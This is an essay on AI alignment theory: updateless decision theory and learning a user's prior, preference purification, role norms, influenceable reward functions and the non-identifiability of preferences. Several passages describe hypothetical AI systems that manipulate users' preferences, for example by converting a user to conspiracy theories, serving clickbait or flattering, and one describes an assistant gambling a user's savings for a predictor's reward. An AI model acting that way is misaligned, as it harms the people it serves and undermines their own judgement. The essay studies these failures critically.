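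Suppose the assistant could first have worked out, from how Maya talks about money, that she is a sceptic. An assistant that has fixed the average as its prior would treat her scepticism as irrelevant to the scheme and invest anyway. By her own beliefs, this would waste her savings. An assistant that learns her prior and acts on it invests only if she is a believer. Before it learns which she is, it can expect 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150.

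### When updateless assistants learn and when they don't

The commenter cousin_it asked why this requires departing from UDT. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation would reveal which is which. A UDT agent with enough time does the calculation and opens the right envelope. Without enough time, it opens neither. Doing the calculation and acting on the result is the best policy according to the agent's prior, so the agent behaves just like one that learns.

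Maya's assistant can do the same if its prior treats the two candidates as rival hypotheses about the world and her behaviour as evidence about which is right. Investing only if she turns out to be a believer is then worth 150, while investing regardless is worth 100. An updateless assistant picks the first policy, so UDT and ordinary updating lead to the same decision here.

Demski replied that the dispute matters when the prior contains trade-offs between possible worlds. Suppose the promoter can predict the assistant's policy, and will pay a bonus of 300 if the schemes are sound and the assistant would have invested even after finding that Maya was a sceptic. Investing regardless is now worth 0.5 × 600 − 0.5 × 100 = 250, while investing only if she is a believer is still worth 150. The updateless assistant therefore invests a sceptic's savings, although her prior implies that the money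 will be lost and no bonus paid. Any bonus above 100 would have the same effect.

The coin bet with the predictor, which decision theorists call counterfactual mugging, works the same way. In Demski's version, a player whose policy is to pay loses $100 on tails and gains $10,000 on heads, so the policy is worth $4,950 on average.

Many people who find the updateless argument attractive would pay once. Demski then has the predictor come back every week, always using the same coin toss. Paying every week has the same odds as paying once, but the possible gain and loss are both larger, so a UDT agent pays forever. By the hundredth week it has given up $10,000 to benefit a world it has known for almost two years isn't the real one. If the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin, the other outcome was never mathematically possible.

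Wei Dai, who devised UDT, thought paying every week seemed fine. Another commenter compared the example to a single mugging with a recurring payment, which shouldn't trouble anyone who accepts the original. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share the intuition, and considered a second example, Lizard World, more persuasive.

An agent's prior gives equal probability to living on Earth and living in a world run by lizards. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and reward any agent whose policy is to act on what it currently knows. An agent that would pay the predictor on Earth forfeits this reward. A UDT agent therefore refuses to pay whenever the reward is worth more than $4,950. It still refuses after seeing that it is on Earth, because it judges policies by its prior. If the lizards' world has a prior probability of only one in a million, a reward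 above about $5 billion is enough to make the agent refuse.

The usual claim that UDT agents pay in a counterfactual mugging assumes that nothing else in the prior interferes. Demski thinks this is implausible for a realistic agent, which needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it is in, because a broad prior will include many strange worlds. One commenter objected that each world that rewards an action may be cancelled out by another that punishes it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

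Wei Dai asked whether UDT is any worse off here than ordinary Bayesian reasoning, since a Bayesian could also start out convinced that a god will reward her after death for never eating apples, and avoid them all her life. Demski replied that evidence can count against the god, a preference for simple hypotheses can make that god improbable, and other people can correct the Bayesian's estimates of what her actions are worth. For a UDT agent, only the starting probability counts, so later evidence and correction do not reduce the weight of Lizard World. Demski also expects a preference for simplicity to help little. Wei Dai's own remedy, starting with a reasonable prior, would work for both kinds of agent, but somebody would have to know what a reasonable prior is.

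### Two conditions for learning

Demski suggests two ways to state the requirement that an agent eventually learn. Let P₀ be the agent's starting prior, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be the probabilities it would have at each later step if it updated on everything it had observed so far.

Demski calls the first condition learning-UDT. For every n, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are the best ones according to Pₙ. This includes the original prior, P₀, so the same actions must eventually be best under it and all the updated priors. In effect, the condition rules out priors that contain a Lizard World that influences the agent forever.

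The second condition is eventual learning. At time t the agent applies UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. The agent may be slow to use its evidence, but it eventually takes every fact into account.

Suppose an assistant takes each fact into account a year after observing it. If the predictor keeps using the same coin toss, the assistant pays 52 times, loses $5,200 and stops. If the predictor tosses a new coin every week, the assistant keeps paying and comes out ahead on average, because it always decides before taking that week's result into account. This is roughly the behaviour Demski wants. For Maya, though, a year's delay could be disastrous, because the promoter would have her savings long before the assistant took her scepticism into account.

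Eventual learning doesn't set the length of the delay. The condition is satisfied by an agent with a delay of a thousand years and also by one with no delay, which isn't updateless at all. Demski uses eventual learning mainly to show that UDT can fail to learn in a way that seems bad, and does not endorse it as a true requirement of rationality. The post leaves open whether any prior is both rich enough to learn from and restricted enough to meet the first condition.

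Defenders of UDT can object to both conditions. An agent that updates will later break plans it now thinks best, so it has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't update. An agent whose prior excludes permanent trade-offs between worlds is deluded if reality contains them, and Demski concedes that it might. Demski replied to the first objection that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would leave its own decision rule alone, though Demski and colleagues sketched a result of that kind the following year. An agent with a broad prior may also notice that its prior is bad and want to change how it uses it.

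The researcher Martín Soto raised a deeper objection, that no general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones. Updating can leave an agent worse off, but an agent that refuses to update must keep relying on its prior. Making an exception for information about which beliefs people endorse doesn't help, since somebody could punish the agent for using that information. The promoter's bonus is an example. Soto would rather study particular environments, for instance to learn which ways of getting information from people are safe.

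Demski suggested updating in some of a series of similar decisions as a compromise, but Soto objected that each single decision still forces a choice. Maya has only one lot of savings, so Soto's objection applies to her. Demski also answered that theorists may assume such punishments away to get clean results, as long as the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly when they occur.

In a December 2025 comment listed in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy compares the conflict to the problem of irreversible mistakes. An agent that wants to avoid such mistakes has to rely on its prior, so it will never discover some opportunities. Kosoy thinks an agent should be updateless about physical facts but should learn about logical ones. Such an agent would presumably keep paying the predictor when the problem uses a coin, but eventually stop when it uses a digit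 of π. Kosoy expects this approach to imply something like eventual learning but has left the proof for later.

It is hard to say which side of this line Maya's prior falls on. Her assistant may need to know both what she believes today, which is a fact about her brain, and what she would conclude if she thought her beliefs through, which is more like the result of a calculation.

### Bargaining between possible worlds

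Another response is to limit how much an agent may sacrifice in one possible world for gains in another. Demski credits the researchers Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor (a pseudonym) with suggesting that possible worlds could be treated as parties to a negotiation. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the benefits of an agreement, picks the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

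*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes a calculation in which the predictor comes five times with the same coin toss and the player starts with $500. Each time she accepts, she loses $100 in the losing world and gains $10,000 in the winning one. Demski assumes that without an agreement each world gets $0. An ordinary UDT agent would maximise the average across the two worlds, with both sides of the coin equally likely.

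| Offers accepted | Wealth in winning world | Wealth in losing world | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

The average rises with every acceptance, so the UDT agent accepts all five offers and is left with nothing in the losing world. The product is highest after two acceptances. A third would increase wealth in the winning world by about half but reduce it in the losing world by a third, so the product would fall slightly.

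An agent that maximised average wealth would be willing to stop at two only if it assigned the coin's winning side a probability of 1/101, so that each offer broke even. The weights the bargain produces are therefore very different from anyone's beliefs about a fair coin.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that each world gets $0 without an agreement. If each kept its $500 instead, accepting an offer could never benefit the losing world, so the player would refuse every offer. Demski acknowledges that the world that pays gets nothing in return, and imagines that the bet is part of a larger deal that benefits both, but the post doesn't specify that deal.

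Demski returned to the idea in *Geometric UDT* (2025) with a more definite proposal. In its example, people value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and a powerful machine will find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The wrong choice is worth nothing.

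| Policy | Average value if only the actual world counts | Average value if both possible worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

If only the actual world counts, a UDT machine learns whether people value puppies or rainbows and makes those. In the last column, people who value puppies also count the puppies the machine would have made if people had valued rainbows, and people who value rainbows also count the rainbows it would have made if people had valued puppies. The machine then makes rainbows whichever it finds people value. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". Giving them a probability of zero would solve the problem, but Demski thinks human values may be like this.

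*Geometric UDT* solves this by changing what happens without an agreement. The machine guarantees each hypothesis at least the value it would get from a learner that updates in the ordinary way, then maximises the product of any gains above that. It can't always make rainbows, because that would leave lovers of puppies with 0 when an ordinary learner would have given them 90. Neither side has anything to trade in this example, so the machine makes what people value.

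Demski believes the same method works for uncertainty about the correct prior. In Maya's case, an ordinary learner leaves a sceptic's savings alone, which is worth 0. Investing regardless is worth −100 by a sceptic's prior, so the promoter's bonus can no longer lead the assistant to do it.

A commenter objected that if people care about both worlds equally, always making rainbows is correct, because rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed for the case where the 50–50 split describes what people want. If it describes their ignorance of what they want, Demski would rather avoid a catastrophe in the case where they turn out to love puppies. Doing so lowers the average from 100 to 95, and people who turn out to value rainbows get 100 instead of 200. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much anyone trusts the 50–50 split.

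The method fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so neither can gain, and the product is zero whatever happens to the other hypotheses. Demski notes that the very broad hypothesis sets common in machine learning would contain such pairs. A possible remedy is to bargain only within a group of hypotheses that very probably includes human values, but this requires a way to choose the group.

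### The prior people would endorse

Learning what Maya believes may not be enough. Suppose the assistant finds that she is a believer because a friend made money from a similar scheme last year. If she thought about it, she might decide that one friend's luck is a poor reason to trust a promoter. An assistant that copied her current prior would copy this mistake too.

Demski prefers to describe the machine as uncertain about which beliefs people would endorse, after first describing it as uncertain about "our prior". Demski finds the first description subtly wrong because it assumes that people already have a settled prior and regard it as the correct one. People, much like the machine, are still working out which prior to use. Macé, Clifton and Kollin had also meant open-minded agents to revise their priors after this kind of reflection.

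Someone who thinks that probabilities are purely subjective will ask how a person could doubt her own prior, when it is the most accurate description of the world she can give. The philosopher Ben Levinstein has shown that if an agent judges possible beliefs by how useful they will be for her later decisions, her own will tend to come out best. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives she can write down in full. Maya can think that a surveyor's beliefs about damp are more accurate than her own without knowing what the surveyor believes. In symbols, she trusts the surveyor if

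P_M(X | P_S(X) = y) = y

where P_M is her probability, P_S is the surveyor's, and X is, for example, the claim that flat A is damp. If she learns that the surveyor thinks damp 80 per cent likely, she will think so too.

The subjectivist can answer that this is ordinary updating, so Maya doesn't need to change her prior. But to update in this way, she must already have considered every opinion the surveyor might hold. Demski points out that her mind would have to contain a model of the surveyor's, which may be at least as large as her own. Modeling her own future beliefs raises the same problem. So one reason to revise a prior afterwards is that it takes less computation than planning for every possible lesson in advance. Demski doesn't want the case for revising priors to rest on this alone, because UDT would then remain the ideal that limited minds approximate.

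If some priors are better than others, there has to be a standard for comparing them, and it has to consider more than accuracy about a single event. The most accurate prior for one coin toss would give probability one to the side that comes up, and nobody means this when they call a coin fair. Demski would call a toss fair if it fits naturally into a series of tosses that comes out close to half heads, with no other pattern that a reasoner of limited intelligence could exploit. By this standard, Maya's assistant can check her beliefs about the scheme against what happened to people who joined similar ones. It has much less evidence for checking her beliefs about a landlord who behaves as no landlord has before.

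Wei Dai also doubts that priors are purely subjective, but thinks finding the right one is a task for philosophy and isn't convinced that it has much to do with learning. Demski agreed that the two problems are very close. Designers still have to know which one they face. More observation of people will reduce the difficulty if it comes from not knowing what they believe. But if nobody knows what people ought to believe before seeing any evidence, observing Maya more closely won't help much, and the assistant needs a way to tell good reasoning about priors from bad.

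The assistant might reason about priors better than people do, and people would have to decide whether to accept its conclusions. *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a programme that pairs AI safety researchers with mentors, describes a project on this problem. The project models human scientific and philosophical progress as one reasoner of limited ability and AI progress as another, and examines when the first should trust the second.

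An assistant that aims at endorsed beliefs can also more easily substitute its own. If it thinks the scheme is a fraud and Maya doesn't, it can always suppose that she would agree after enough reflection. Before acting on that guess, it could show her what happened to investors in earlier schemes and see whether she changes her mind.

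## Fourth view: aim at norms or considered judgement instead of present preferences

The first three views all assume that there is something about Maya for the assistant to find out, such as her utility function, her beliefs or the prior she would endorse. On the fourth view, people often have no settled preference until a situation makes them form one, and an assistant can easily influence it. Its defenders want the assistant to aim at something other than present preferences, such as norms that suit its role or the judgement a person would reach after careful thought.

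### When there is no settled preference to recover

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received a mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups were choosing between going home with a mug and going home with money, so the difference looks irrational. But the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and an assistant would have no reason to think that the midpoint, $5.12, was the true value.

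In another experiment they describe, workers chose a free snack for the following week. They picked unhealthy snacks more often late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. An assistant that accounts for hunger can predict both choices, but still can't determine whether a worker really prefers an apple or a Mars bar. We can correct a faulty thermometer's readings because the room has a real temperature. But if a worker's preference depends on how hungry she is when asked, there may be no true preference for the assistant to infer.

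Choosing can also create a preference. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Suppose Maya has no preference between flats A and B and accepts the assistant's suggestion of A. A month later she may sincerely prefer A, and the assistant will conclude that it guessed correctly. But she might have come to prefer B if the assistant had suggested it, so her satisfaction doesn't show whether the assistant discovered her preference or produced it.

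### The dispute over an inner rational agent

Economists faced this problem before AI researchers did, because they usually judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. Many behavioural economists respond with what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. An assistant that corrects for human error does much the same.

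Infante and colleagues argue that this approach pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts through things like hunger and inattention. But the economists who rely on this picture assume that the inner agent is rational without describing its psychology or explaining how it forms its preferences.

One target is Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's example of a cafeteria director who has to decide which food to display most prominently, knowing that customers tend to take whatever they notice first. Sunstein and Thaler say that the customers have no well-formed preferences here, so the director can't simply give them what they would have chosen on their own. Yet they also want such "nudges" to make people better off as judged by the people themselves. If the customers have no preference between cake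 and fruit until they see the counter, it is unclear which judgement the director should respect.

Defenders of purification answer that they don't need an inner agent. Suppose someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets every binge. Her attitudes would fit together better if she ate fruit, and an observer can see this without assuming that a perfectly rational self is hidden inside her. *On the Econ within* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to Hausman, acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach it criticises.

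The defence works for the sugar binges because the woman's regret and her concern for her health both favour fruit. It works less well for the mug. A student could become consistent by valuing the mug at $3.12 in both situations or at $7.12 in both, and consistency doesn't favour either figure.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. If several suppliers sell identical energy under complicated tariffs, a customer who picks an expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever she thinks of them. An assistant can safely correct that mistake, but there is no similar standard for ranking flats A and B.

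### Four theses about preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a broader case against treating preferences as the foundation of alignment. They criticise four theses:

1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
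3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as fully as possible.

These assumptions are common. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. They found the papers through citations of four influential works, mostly on training with human feedback, so the sample probably over-represents methods that rely on preference data.

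Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against the claim that people roughly maximise utility, repeating some objections to the noisy-choice model and adding others. The reward functions researchers normally use score each moment separately, so they can't easily represent a wish to keep a promise. A single utility function also can't represent incomplete preferences, such as those of someone who can't rank a democracy where she risks severe poverty against a secure country without political freedom.

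They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking leaves out much of what an assistant needs to know. In their account, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, then weighs those standards against each other if she can, and finally decides. Suppose Maya prefers quiet flats. If this is because traffic wakes her, a flat on a busy road with a bedroom at the back may suit her. If it is because she works at home all day, that flat may be too noisy. Her past choices could be the same in both cases, but the reason changes what the assistant should look for next.

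The usual argument that rational agents must maximise expected utility is that others could exploit them if they didn't. Suppose Maya can't rank flat A against flat B, even if A comes with a parking space. She swaps A with parking for B, then swaps B for A without parking, and ends up with something worse than she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap without having to rank A against B.

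Even if the argument worked, we could predict little from it about what an advanced AI system would do, because a system that does nothing maximises some utility function too. Expected utility theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. A person can use it to work out how to pursue her aims, but not to decide whether to value animal lives or give up some equality for efficiency.

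The thesis that an assistant should satisfy one person's preferences is hard to apply when those preferences change. If Maya misread the commuting time, the assistant can aim at what she would want if she knew the facts, or even what she would want after also thinking for longer. But if she comes to love gardens after living with one, she is not necessarily better informed or more rational than before, so the idea of an informed preference doesn't settle whether her earlier or later preference counts. People also adapt their preferences to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and satisfying those preferences may not be good for them.

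The case for combining many people's preferences often rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose every person and the AI system maximise expected utility, everyone has the same beliefs, and the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility function and w₁ is its weight. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them requires comparing how much different people gain or lose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a central system could not feasibly do the calculation for all of humanity, and that no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial.

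People's survey answers may also not reflect everything that matters. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but this is only evidence about their enjoyment and doesn't account for the writers' claims to their work.

### Norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as the rules of the road for a self-driving car or an ideal of good assistance for a general-purpose assistant. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. If she faces a hard choice between options she can't compare, it helps her understand them without pretending that one is better. It respects the values behind her requests and lets them develop without manipulating her. It also considers other people, and might refuse to help her hurt someone.

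Suppose Maya wants her assistant to lie to a landlord about her income. An assistant that only matched her preferences would have a reason to lie. A norm that tenants and landlords had both agreed to would presumably forbid the lie, and Maya would benefit from the same norm when a landlord's assistant described a flat to her.

They argue that companies already train language models on norms to some extent, even if the companies call this learning preferences. A person rating two answers is usually judging which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, and may have no personal use for either. The ratings are then evidence about a standard for good answers.

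On this proposal, the people affected by a system should negotiate its norms and settle on ones that none of them could reasonably reject. Copyright holders, for example, might get a veto over the copying of their work even if most users want it copied. Sugden proposes something similar in economics. Collins writes in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to judge economic arrangements by contractarianism, which appeals to agreement between people, instead of by utilitarianism.

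If people fail to agree on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that designers can sometimes use norms that people would have agreed to if they had negotiated. People can also use separate assistants with different norms where a system hardly affects anyone else. Disagreement is more dangerous when one person's system can seriously harm others, and here Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can only hope that people will negotiate at least minimal safety standards. They also argue that people will agree on norms more easily than on a single ranking of all outcomes. That is plausible for a rule against lying to landlords, but less plausible for rules about when an assistant may override the person it serves.

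### How an assistant can change what it is trying to satisfy

The estate agent who showed Maya sea views until she cared about little else ended up with a satisfied client. An assistant could also change what its users want, without anyone intending it, because its training rewards satisfaction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by extending the standard framework for planning over time.

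In the standard framework, an AI system acts in a series of world states and receives a reward at each step. The extended model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change both the world and θ. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good by a person's present standards and bad by her later ones. The total value of what happens is:

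U = Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the system's action, and R_θ is the reward by the standards of someone in cognitive state θ. To use the formula, designers have to decide which θ to apply at each step.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. No policy is best by both his original standards and a believer's, because the system should never show him the theories by the first, even after he has become a believer, and should always show them by the second. If each exposure is scored by Bob's standards at the time, the first scores −100 and each later one scores 100. The system is ahead by the third exposure, so it converts him.

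The mathematics alone can't show whose standards should count. Most readers will feel that Bob's original standards should, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a change that seems desirable, such as learning to enjoy something worthwhile.

The obvious remedy, using only the standards a person starts with, gives the system a reason to preserve those standards. If Bob starts as a believer, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he ever loses his belief. This remedy also leaves the system with an incentive to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial ambition will push him into becoming a poet and keep encouraging him, however miserable he gets.

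Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead won't spend three steps converting Bob, but it will show him clickbait, which earns an immediate reward and reduces his trust later. A longer horizon lets the system account for that lost trust, but also gives it time to gain more reward by changing him. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of problems where the person's standards can change only once and irreversibly, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon whenever their average reward would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it.

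They compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise:

| Definition | Whose standards count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections to being changed don't count |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in her early views or make her later self miserable |
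| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the system | It can't help her standards improve beyond that, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | It permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
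| Privileged reward | One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it may still change her |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often only inaction is allowed |

Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of standards the person could come to have. Among these policies, it picks one that can't be improved by one set of standards without becoming worse by another. Nobody can then complain that a past or future self would have been better off without the system. But ParetoUD would rule out a weekend in a flat with a garden if it were worth −1 to Maya by her present standards and 10 by the standards she would have afterwards. In Bob's case, it allows only doing nothing.

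These small invented examples prove that each definition can fail, but not how often it would in practice. But Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every set of standards and how each action would change them, so their problem remains even if preference inference works perfectly. A real assistant would have to learn all this from behaviour. They suggest that flattery by language models fits the pattern, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

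Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a related problem with assistants that take on a new objective with every instruction. If such an assistant adds up its rewards across instructions, it can get more reward by persuading the user to ask for easier things. They suggest designing it to treat different sequences of instructions as incomparable, so that it has no reason to prefer one sequence to another but still tries to carry out whatever instruction it is given. They say it is unclear how to build this into large systems.

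Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either build very cautious systems or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose values are changing without having solved the theoretical problem. Friends also pay attention to how a person wants her preferences to change, which the paper's model cannot directly express.

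### Constructive Alignment

*Constructive Alignment* makes such wishes central. It proposes that an assistant try to improve a person's well-being only within certain limits on how it may change her.

The model represents the state of the world, the person's beliefs and her preferences, all of which change as she interacts with the assistant. Her preferences have layers, from momentary wants and practical goals to her sense of identity and most general values. The model also separates what the assistant does from how the interaction is set up, such as how an app frames the options. For example, an assistant might describe every flat honestly in an app that always lists the most expensive one first. Designers and institutions control the setup, so they share responsibility for its effects.

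There are five conditions on acceptable influence:

- **Inner coherence.** The assistant should not create too much conflict between layers of preference. If Maya takes on extra work to support her family and then never sees them, her practical goal is undermining the commitment behind it.
- **Reflective endorsement.** By the standards she has at the end of the period, she should not regret what happened too much.
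- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should stay close to what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. One limit applies to the gap at any moment and another to the sum of the gaps over time.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The assistant should not be expected to make her factual beliefs less accurate where they affect her preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less reliable its estimate of her preferences, the more the assistant should protect her ability to shape her own future.

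Some of these conditions are inadequate on their own. Reflective endorsement alone has the same weakness as final reward, since Maya would approve of how the estate agent changed her tastes. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent such changes, but it can also block good ones. Suppose living near a park leaves Maya's preferences 0.1 units away from the baseline every week from then on. A total allowance of 2 units would run out after 20 weeks, even if she is glad of the change.

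The coherence condition also has a gap. An assistant could reduce the conflict between Maya's work and her family by helping her work less, or by gradually persuading her to care less about her family. Both would lower the measure of conflict, so the other conditions would have to rule out the persuasion.

The proposal to preserve options is easiest to apply to Maya's choice of flat. Suppose the right flat is worth 2 to her and the wrong one is worth 0. The assistant can sign a long lease, or pay 0.3 extra for a monthly one that lets her move for a further 0.8 if the flat turns out to be wrong. If the assistant is only 50 per cent sure which flat is right, the long lease is worth 1 on average and the monthly lease 2 − 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.3. If it is 90 per cent sure, the long lease is worth 1.8 and the monthly lease 1.62. (This ignores the time she spends in the wrong flat.)

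An assistant that trusts its probabilities already has a reason to keep Maya's options open when it is unsure. The separate condition of keeping them open matters more when the assistant doesn't trust its probabilities, or when her preferences may change during the lease. *Constructive Alignment* counts her freedom to revise her beliefs and values among these options, so an assistant could fail the condition by narrowing what she thinks about, even if she could leave the flat at any time. This is the only one of the five conditions without a mathematical constraint, so it is hard to say how much extra rent or inconvenience the assistant should accept to meet it.

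The paper presents the framework as a sketch and leaves open how to measure differences between preferences, how much influence to allow and which baseline to use. A baseline of no intervention makes little sense for someone with an addiction, because leaving her alone may preserve the harm. For a teaching system, the right baseline may be a human tutor. Choosing a baseline and limits therefore involves much of the same difficulty that Carroll and colleagues found in choosing whose standards count. But the framework makes these choices explicit, so people can argue about them before anyone builds the system.

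### Norms must also be learned from people

Defenders of preference inference can reply that norms don't free an assistant from human error, because whoever tells it what the norms are also has limited time, knowledge and self-control. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) favours moving beyond fixed preferences, but acknowledges that people give ambiguous, biased and incomplete evidence about their values, and that different values can lead to the same behaviour.

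Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on ratings from people most of whom don't notice certain kinds of discrimination. Such a model will cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, who are often better informed, but someone then has to decide who those people are. Considered judgement is no easier to observe. To infer what Maya would think after reflection, an assistant needs a model of how she reasons and where she goes wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models that explain errors as the result of limited computation, and these models refine the first view.

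There are still good reasons to expect fewer errors about norms than about individual preferences, at least for norms that people already understand well. Many people can discuss a rule against manipulation in advance, when nobody is hungry, in a hurry or about to sign a lease. They can publish it, test it on cases and correct it when it fails. One rule also covers many users, whereas an assistant has to learn each person's taste in flats separately. But negotiators can overlook a possibility, just as Maya overlooked damp.

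Norms also can't replace the wishes of the person being helped. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, separately from learning how to help given those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* treats a person's preferences and beliefs as hidden, so the assistant has to infer them from what the person says and does. Maya's assistant could follow a norm of describing both flats honestly and not pushing her towards the one that pays a commission, and still not know which flat she would be happier in.

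An assistant needs to know facts about a person even to follow a norm about when to step in. Most people would agree that an assistant should point out a mistake and leave a matter of taste alone. If Maya turns down a quiet flat, the assistant can follow that norm only if it knows whether she misread the map or likes living on a busy street.

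## Can error, false belief and preference be told apart?

Suppose Maya chooses flat A, which is near her work. She may value closeness and have chosen well. She may value quiet and wrongly believe that A is quiet. Or she may value quiet, know that A is noisy, and have chosen badly because she was tired and the estate agent was waiting for an answer. The choice looks the same in all three cases, but an assistant acting for her should respond differently to each. If she values closeness, it should sign the lease. If she is wrong about the noise, it should tell her that the flat is noisy. If she was tired and rushed, it should suggest that she wait until the next day to decide.

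Watching her for longer may help. If she switches to B as soon as she hears about the traffic, she probably had a false belief. But even an assistant that could watch her indefinitely would need something besides her behaviour to draw that conclusion.

### Many explanations fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an assistant that can already predict what a person will do in every situation. They explain her behaviour with a utility function and a planner, which is whatever turns the utility function into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes:

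p(R) = π

Here R is the utility function, p is the planner and π is everything she would do. The assistant knows π and has to infer R from it. But every possible utility function fits, because for each one there is a planner that turns it into exactly this behaviour. The assistant is like someone trying to work out the first of two numbers knowing only that they add up to 10.

Whatever the assistant does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some utility function consistent with everything it has seen.

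Preferring simple explanations, as scientists do, is not enough to rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they construct three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be.

| Planner | Utility function | What it would mean for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her actual behaviour whatever she values | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
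| Takes the action with the highest immediate utility | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is exactly right |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate utility | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is exactly wrong |

Any explanation that fits her behaviour, including the true one, contains enough information to generate it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. The three absurd explanations add only a few lines to that shortest program, so they are close to the minimum length. The argument works in any programming language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers. Measures of complexity that also count computing time don't avoid the problem.

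Reversing the signs of both the planner and the utility function gives another explanation that fits the same behaviour. If Maya wants to live near her work and is good at getting what she wants, her behaviour also fits someone who wants to live far away and is extremely bad at getting what they want. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, so favouring simpler explanations can't rule it out.

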